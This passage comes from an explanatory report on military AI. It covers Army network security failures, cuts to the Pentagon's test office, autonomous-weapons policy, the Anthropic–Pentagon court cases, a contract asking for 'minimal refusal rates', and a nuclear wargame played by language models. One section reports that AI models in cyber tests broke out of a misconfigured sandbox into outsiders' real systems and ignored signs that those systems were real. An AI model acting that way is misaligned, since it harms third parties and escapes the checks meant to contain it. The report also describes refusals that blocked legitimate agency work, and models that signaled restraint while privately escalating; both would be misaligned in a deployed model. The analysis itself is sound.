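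Jeans, reporting for Reuters, described further failures in the Navy's drone-boat tests. These reports show that a firm that builds only for the military has still had failures in fairly ordinary conditions. They don't show that Anduril is less reliable than its competitors, because they cover one famous company and nobody has published comparable counts for the others.

### A network that worked before it was secure

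Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the Army's new battlefield network connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and said it had a working version in a battlefield test eight weeks later. During a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers used the system for 26 howitzer missions alongside crews using the old equipment. Anduril said the new system was much faster.

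On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, signed a memo about Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system. "We cannot control who sees what," he wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

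Breaking Defense obtained the memo first. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quoted Chiulli's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Luckey told reporters that Lattice already had the missing security features but that the company had left them out of the first prototype. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army find and reduce such risks.

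Luckey's explanation is believable, and developers often leave access controls out of a first version. But it means people tested the network in the field without features that a war would require. A tester who checks only whether the howitzers fire on time will pass a system that an enemy spy can read. Fortunately, someone in the Army was responsible for checking the network's security.

The network's later record is better. Soldiers of the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions have tried it repeatedly since September 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. By August 2026 it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and each application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it was added. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing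 its AI battlefield future* (2026).

Reporters who visited an exercise in the Mojave Desert that summer also heard about problems that a simulator might never reveal. Connectivity failures cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform. Others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned their tablets. In an earlier version, troops had to type long passwords repeatedly in moving vehicles while wearing combat gloves, until commanders pushed the vendors to redesign the login. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands one of the divisions, told Axios that the system was "ready but not done." The Army has asked for $4 billion to continue in fiscal 2027.

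### Models that broke out of their tests

AI developers run cybersecurity evaluations to measure how well a model can break into practice systems. In some of these tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real systems belonging to outsiders. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed its model's breach, and The Indian Express reported Google's confirmation in September.

Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned, meaning the models' developers did not want it, but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. UK government testers reported a separate case.

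The testers failed to seal the practice environment, and the models did not stop despite signs of a mistake. The models' failure is especially worrying for an army, because military exercises often mix real and simulated equipment. An AI agent could damage a real network if it assumes everything is an exercise, but it could be useless for training if it treats everything as real.

Weapons testers have long planned for products going out of control. The Altius drones came down during Air Force tests, where the military could clear the area beforehand, but the companies that the labs' models broke into had not agreed to take part in a test. Still, the labs found faults that they might otherwise have discovered only after a customer was using the models, and Anthropic published an account that other developers and buyers can learn from.

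Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that US officials were responding to the incidents by working with the companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc." Secrecy may be reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but it makes it harder for a foreign buyer, or an American officer outside the talks, to judge whether the labs have fixed the problem.

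### What happened before ChatGPT and Grok reached the troops

OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that it would put a custom ChatGPT on the Pentagon's internal AI portal (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, the company expected to launch it in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). It arrived on August 31, nearly seven months after the announcement.

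Most public information about the checks in between concerns security, such as the months of testing that Tucker reported for ChatGPT. ChatGPT and Grok both hold an Impact Level 5 rating, which covers the environment in which a model runs. The rating does not measure how often a model makes errors, such as misreading a supply table.

This may be acceptable for much of the portal's work. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff can build customized versions of ChatGPT for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. Someone will probably notice a wrong hotel date on such a form. The Pentagon also plans to add features, so the product will keep changing after its approval. One official said the department was "moving at wartime speed" to experiment and deploy faster than its adversaries adapt.

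Using the same models inside Maven requires stronger evidence, because a wrong summary there could affect a decision to strike. A good test would give analysts realistic reports containing known errors, let half the analysts use the model, and count the errors each group caught. This would be closer to an operational test than to a benchmark, and the Pentagon's test office could oversee such work if it had enough people.

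### The shrinking test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to drop work that was redundant or not required by law. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and help the military deploy the best systems faster. The office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

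The authorized civilian posts in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 for January 2026, so the figure of 30 is out of date.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
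| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cyber team, whose skills are needed for both battlefield networks and language models, is almost back to its old size. The land warfare team has only 5 of its former 19 posts.

The office also oversees fewer programs, 173 in fiscal 2025 compared with 265 a year earlier, but each person has more to do. The four warfare teams had 62 posts in May 2025, or about one for every four programs, and 28 in January 2026, or about one for every six. The May rows add up to only 89 of the 126 posts, so the earlier workload may have been even lighter.

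Hegseth's argument deserves some weight, because the services have their own test teams and a second layer of checks can delay a useful weapon. Cutting only duplicate work would have done little harm, but GAO found that the office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, according to Breaking Defense, and it had caused problems for Anduril's first Ghost drones in Ukraine.

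The cuts also interrupted a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, which limited staff's access to those data for about two months. The cuts left staff with fewer secure rooms where they could handle classified information.

Newer firms often benefit from faster purchasing, and the office oversees little of it. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programs on the "middle tier of acquisition," a route that lets the military buy new technology without some of the traditional steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that as of February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing, but GAO did not report a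 confirmed case.

By July 31, 2026, the office had also removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, had demanded an explanation from Hegseth. For decades, these reports gave the public an independent view of major weapons, which a lab's own system card cannot provide. Without them, people outside the government have to rely much more on leaks and the suppliers' own statements.

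Public standards for language models are less developed. Impact Level 5 is public, but it is a security standard. In December 2024, the test office published *DoD Manual 5000.101*, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, less than six months before Hegseth cut most of the office's posts. The manual gives guidance on how to test such systems but doesn't set a score that ChatGPT or Grok must reach before an analyst can use it for targeting.

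A useful standard would set a separate maximum rate of harmful errors for each job, because a model that drafts travel forms can safely make more mistakes than one that summarizes strike intelligence. It would also require testers to use questions the supplier has never seen and to test again after each major update. At 3,000 trials or more per job, repeating the tests would be a lot of work for an office with 45 posts.

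GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programs. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. As of June 2026, the office was still analyzing how many people it would need.

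## Who sets limits on autonomous weapons

The US military's main policy on whether a drone may attack without human approval is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Some suppliers add their own limits, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in two courts over what the government may do to a supplier that insists on them.

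### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, the military must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.

Developers have to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the area and time the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Trained operators must be able to understand what the weapon is doing and know how to switch it off.

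Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development starts and again before troops receive the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Emil Michael, who also negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, but not the separate legal review.

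The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop," though people often describe it as guaranteeing one. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgment requires broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

Suppose a commander sends ten drones over a valley for 40 minutes to destroy missile launchers. She chose the valley, the time and the type of target, and she knows how the drones performed in tests, but she never sees the truck that one of them attacks. The directive could permit this mission if the senior officials had approved the weapon.

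The flexibility is justified because a warship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve every shot. The directive therefore exempts supervised weapons that defend against such attacks from the senior review. But the flexibility also lets the Pentagon write the standard, interpret it and decide when to waive the review.

In February 2026, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon still cited the January 2023 version of the directive. It is unclear whether officials have amended the directive since then. Congress requires the defense secretary to notify its defense committees within 30 days of any change, but the public might not learn of a change until much later.

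In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. In June, a presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The memo would stop a lab from switching off a model during a battle, but it could also delay a lab in correcting a dangerous fault, because the correction would modify the model.

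### Four ways to stop a drone from firing by itself

Lawmakers, officials or a supplier may want a person to approve every target before a drone attacks. They could require this in a law, directive or contract, build the requirement into the drone, or train an AI model to refuse to take part without that approval.

| Limit | Who can lift it | How someone might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law or directive | Congress can change a law, and the Pentagon can change or waive its own directive | Legal review, congressional oversight, an investigation after a strike, a leak |
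| Contract term | The military and the supplier together, or the military alone by changing supplier | Usage records, if the supplier can see them, or a whistleblower |
| Technical design | Anyone able to alter the software or hardware | Inspection, testing, the drone's own logs |
| Model refusal | Anyone able to retrain the model, and sometimes a user who rewords a request | Testing, or a review of saved requests and answers |

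A law has the widest reach because it applies no matter which company built the drone. The directive applies just as broadly within the Pentagon, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European lab that refused a military use "would be relying on its contract," Constantin says.

A contract term covers only the supplier's own product, and the supplier may be unable to check whether the military complies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little Anthropic could see of the military's use of Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit." A monitor gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor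 could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous strike, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from news reports.

A limit built into a weapon can work without anyone watching. An engineer might design a drone so that its warhead stays locked until an operator sends a code for one particular target. The lock would hold even if an exhausted officer forgot the rule. But enemy jamming would block the code, making the drone useless in some of the places where troops most need it. The military would then have a strong motive to ask for a version without the lock, and a defense firm that depends on the military would have a strong motive to supply it.

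A user knows at once when a model refuses a request and may complain, but when the model answers a request it should have refused, the user gets what he wanted and nobody has a reason to report it.

A model also needs information about how its answer will be used. If a program sends it a photograph with a prompt to pick out the vehicle that looks most like a missile launcher, the request could come from a training exercise or from a drone about to attack. A developer could train the model to refuse all such requests, but that would make it useless to an analyst who only wants help reading photographs.

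### What the companies have promised

Anthropic prohibits lethal autonomous warfare because it doubts that Claude is reliable enough. It also prohibits mass surveillance of Americans. On surveillance, Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address" and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, according to the district court's order.

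The prohibition therefore does not cover all weapons. In his February statement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical too. The prohibition would still allow Claude to rank targets for an officer to approve.

The prohibition is also hard to apply in borderline cases. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor is watching and can stop it, as with a ship's missile defenses. Anthropic might therefore accept a weapon that the Pentagon considers autonomous. A Lawfare columnist who supports Anthropic's lawsuit and calls the government's action "a gross abuse" still advised the company that its red lines "need some refinement."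 Military planners could reasonably want written confirmation, before a war, of whether the prohibition covers missile defense.

xAI, which reportedly accepted "all lawful use" and bid in the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, appears to have set no comparable limit. Elon Musk signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Entering the contest doesn't strictly contradict the letter, since a swarm can obey spoken orders and still need a person to approve each attack. But xAI has not explained where it would draw the line.

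The defense firms' leaders have mostly stated their positions in interviews. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TechCrunch in 2024 that American weapons would not become fully autonomous, meaning that an algorithm would not make the final decision to kill. He said: "Congress doesn't want that. No one wants that." However, Congress has not passed a law against such weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit them.

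Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens has said he wants "an accountable, responsible party in the loop" for decisions that could kill. Palmer Luckey, another co-founder, is more skeptical of broad prohibitions. In a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, he asked what moral high ground there was in a land mine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank. An Anduril spokesperson later said Luckey had not meant that robots should decide on their own to kill people.

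Luckey's comparison is a fair argument for smarter mines but a weaker one for drones, because a drone can search a whole town instead of waiting in one place, and a fault in its software can repeat in every copy. Stephens's position is compatible with the valley mission, where the commander is accountable for the attack although she never saw the truck. His position might not satisfy someone who wants a person to look at each target.

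These remarks are not enforceable promises, and they leave open what Shield AI's software should do if an enemy cuts the connection to an armed drone. Nobody can approve a target without that connection, so the drone must either abandon the attack or continue on earlier instructions. Anduril and Shield AI build the software that would determine which it does. Anthropic, which wrote its limit into a contract, sells a product that usually has a much less direct role in firing weapons.

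### Can a model in the cloud be part of a weapon?

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only terms keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, which need a model on board.

A drone can't rely on a cloud model in the last moments of an attack. Suppose the drone flies at 30 meters a second and the model takes two seconds to receive a picture and reply. The drone travels 60 meters in that time, which is too far for the reply to help it hit a moving truck. If the enemy is jamming the link, no reply arrives.

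Target selection usually happens earlier, though. A cloud model running thousands of miles away could analyze surveillance footage, identify a truck as a launcher and add its position to a strike plan. A drone with simple navigation software could then fly there and explode, without a language model or a network connection. The drone is semi-autonomous under the directive if an officer examined the evidence and chose the truck. But if another program sent the position directly to the drone, the cloud model in effect selected the target.

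The D.C. Circuit similarly said in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude could be deployed so that it identifies a military target, determines that the conditions for an attack are satisfied "and launches a weapon strike." This sequence doesn't depend on which computer runs the model.

Even a model that doesn't choose targets can cause a mistaken attack if it relays an order incorrectly. In the drone contest, OpenAI limited its part to turning spoken commands into digital instructions. Suppose an officer says, "Search the ridge, but leave the road alone," and the model omits the second half. The drones may then attack a vehicle on the road. The officer could catch the mistake by checking the instructions before the drones move, but he is less likely to do so if he is giving a new order every minute.

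OpenAI's contract adds a second protection. Under the wording it published, the Pentagon may not use its model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This may exclude very little, because the directive requires human judgment rather than human control, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. OpenAI also says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later loosening the directive would not loosen the contract. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the contract improves on a plain "all lawful uses" clause.

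Running the model in the cloud also lets OpenAI apply its own filters. It may notice, for example, that a program is requesting target positions every few seconds with no sign of a person reading them. A company whose model runs on someone else's drone can't monitor use this way. The cloud-only term is therefore more convincing as a way to detect misuse than as proof that the model is outside the weapon.

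It also applies only to the models OpenAI keeps on its servers. A weapons maker could adapt one of the company's open-weight models to run on a machine with enough computing power, much as EdgeRunner AI did for laptops, and OpenAI could not cut off access to it.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. According to the district court's order, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei and Michael began exchanging emails and draft contract terms on December 4.

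On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued the memo requiring "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. One section was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Six days later, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed limits. He wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

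Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

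Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which started the migration off Claude.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On March 9, it sued in San Francisco's federal district court over a procurement law known as Section 3252, and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The district judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation on March 26, according to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026).

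On April 8, the appeals court declined to suspend the second. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded its powers under Section 3252. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear that case.

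Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September decision let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work. The decision did not revive Hegseth's much broader ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which Lin had found unlawful.

### The government's best argument

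Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides appeared to want much the same thing, but they could not agree on who should decide in a doubtful case.

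The government mainly argues that troops have to know whether a tool will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, criticized Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the maker of an essential AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses."

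Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, found several reasons for such uncertainty. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Another reason was the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in the Maduro raid, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, the judges noted that media reports Anthropic itself had submitted described the company raising concerns with Palantir.

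Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch." Katsas accepted that the company might not be able to access a model already running on a classified network. But the Pentagon, he wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." It will need newer versions, and Anthropic trains each of them.

There is also a democratic argument against letting companies set these limits. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls Anthropic's approach "reverse regulation" because a private company sets terms for public institutions. The article argues that companies should not settle fundamental questions about privacy and national security by restricting how customers use their products, though such restrictions are usually legal and common. A company with different values could use the same power to impose limits that most citizens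 would reject.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to declare Anthropic a security threat. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the department wanted a different supplier.

### Anthropic's best argument

Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to choose its supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice. She thought the government's behavior showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Afterwards, the department kept negotiating and told the company "we are very close here." By August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

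The government also had little evidence. Lin, who wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," found that the government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The government had backed away from the memo's suggestion of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said to the press.

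She also gave a more innocent account of why Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The US public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The episode supports the government's claim that refusals can interrupt legitimate work, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military system.

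### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from the statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use, among other things. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny.

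Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but said the definition depends on the company's actions rather than its reasons for them.

The courts disagreed more directly on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but did not think it had caused the designation. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Katsas points out that the company had argued for AI limits since its founding, and that the Pentagon still gave it a contract in 2025. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

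This timeline is the majority's best evidence, but it doesn't rule out a mixed motive. Officials could have been willing to end the contract over the disputed term, then chosen a harsher penalty because the company embarrassed them in public. Lin's findings about the government's behavior in the same weeks fit that explanation rather well.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law and did not reach the free speech question. She argued that the words around "manipulate," such as "sabotage" and "maliciously," point to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes this passage in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary reverses her position, saying she argued that Anthropic did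 fall within the law's definition.

She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotage and spying, though Katsas is right that the phrase "any person" is broad. The majority's reasoning also applies well beyond general model labs. A defense firm that built a drone that cannot attack without an operator's code, and refused to remove the lock in the next version, would also be controlling a product in a way that denies the military a function it wants. A defense firm is less likely than Anthropic to refuse, but if it did, the ruling would give it little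 protection.

Before the decision, two of the judges had focused largely on the technology itself. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But if unpredictability makes Claude a supply chain risk, the models that replaced it have the same problem. Anthropic differed from the developers of those models because it refused a contract term.

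In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also objects to the lack of advance notice. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases are encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. For now, suppliers negotiating with the Pentagon have to treat the September ruling as the law.

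### A request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has also tried to limit how often a model refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. In one of them, a heavily redacted update (labeled "P00003") to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the Pentagon asks for a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates."

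OpenAI denies that it accepted this. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said the document seemed to be an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the wording and that the department had agreed to take it out. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

It is unclear whether the document with the clause was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate page shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to some version of P00003 on February 6. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. An aide to Michael blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing."

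The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, as Evans's account of rejecting it also implies. They don't settle whether OpenAI agreed to it, because government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and a company would take a considerable risk by flatly denying a term that a court case could later expose.

The request is understandable, since an army engineer may need to ask how much explosive would bring down a bridge. But a refusal rate is a poor measure of whether a model behaves properly, because it does not distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones.

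Suppose a model refuses 200 of 10,000 military requests, and five of the refused requests would have broken the law of war. A developer required to bring refusals below ten could keep those five refusals and remove nearly all the others, but a model that refused nothing would score better. A safer contract would set separate targets for answering legitimate requests and refusing unlawful ones, with military lawyers writing the test cases for both.

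## Whether either supplier makes escalation more likely

The rules and contracts for military AI are mostly meant to separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. But a lawful decision can still cause escalation, a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that may be unintended. AI could contribute by giving leaders bad advice, which is mainly a risk of the general labs' language models, or by making weapons react faster than people can intervene, which is mainly a risk of the defense firms' autonomous weapons and targeting software.

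### A bad memo and a nervous boat

A language model could contribute to escalation even if people make every decision and no weapon acts on its own. Suppose the truck under the trees is one of 40 vehicles that analysts using Maven Smart System have labeled as missile launchers this week. A general asks a language model what the enemy is planning. The model's training data included many accounts of launchers leaving their bases before an attack but few of launchers leaving for routine exercises, which people seldom write about. It predicts that an attack is likely and recommends striking first. The general agrees and bombs the launchers, which turn out to be on an exercise, and the enemy fires the ones that survived.

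Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats that may return fire without human approval. A faulty sensor on one boat registers a flare as a shot, so the boat fires. The other boat fires back, nearby boats join in, and within a minute both navies have lost vessels. Even a very rare fault could matter. If the boats meet 50 times a day and this error occurs once in 10,000 meetings, it will happen nearly twice a year on average.

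Either kind of supplier can pose more than one of these risks. Palantir's platform runs the labs' language models and also shortens the time between spotting a target and hitting it. The Army targeting cell that used Maven to match one from 2003 had about a hundredth as many people, and so fewer who might question a target. The labs' models can act quickly too. Some broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. If a military's AI agent did that to a foreign government, the government might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack.

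### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The most widely discussed recent experiment on AI and escalation is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

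On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. These did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even a warning, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

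The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of four escalation levels. Tactical use means a nuclear strike on a military target, while strategic strikes threaten or destroy cities.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
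| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14 percent represents two games, and in both an accident turned a less extreme choice into full nuclear war. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game.

No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. The list included eight such options, starting with symbolic gestures of restraint, but the mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Models did this 45 times, in about 7 percent of their actions.

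GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then, with two turns left, ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, where Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets," but an accident turned them into an attack on cities.

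Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate but didn't rule escalation out, and that a deadline could overcome this effect. He can't prove this from outside the company. But the result is a reason for militaries to test models under deadlines as well as in open-ended exercises, because real crises often have deadlines.

### What the game rewarded

The game's scoring favored aggression. Whichever side chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession could only lose territory, and killing civilians did not lower a side's score. Threats to destroy cities also gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules gave both sides a reason to use one.

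Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the enemy was preparing a massive strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action." Gemini's deliberate nuclear war took place in that scenario. Payne also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so a model that behaved erratically in this role was partly following its instructions.

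Payne replies that the models behaved very differently even though they received the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but much weaker evidence of how aggressive any of them would be outside the game.

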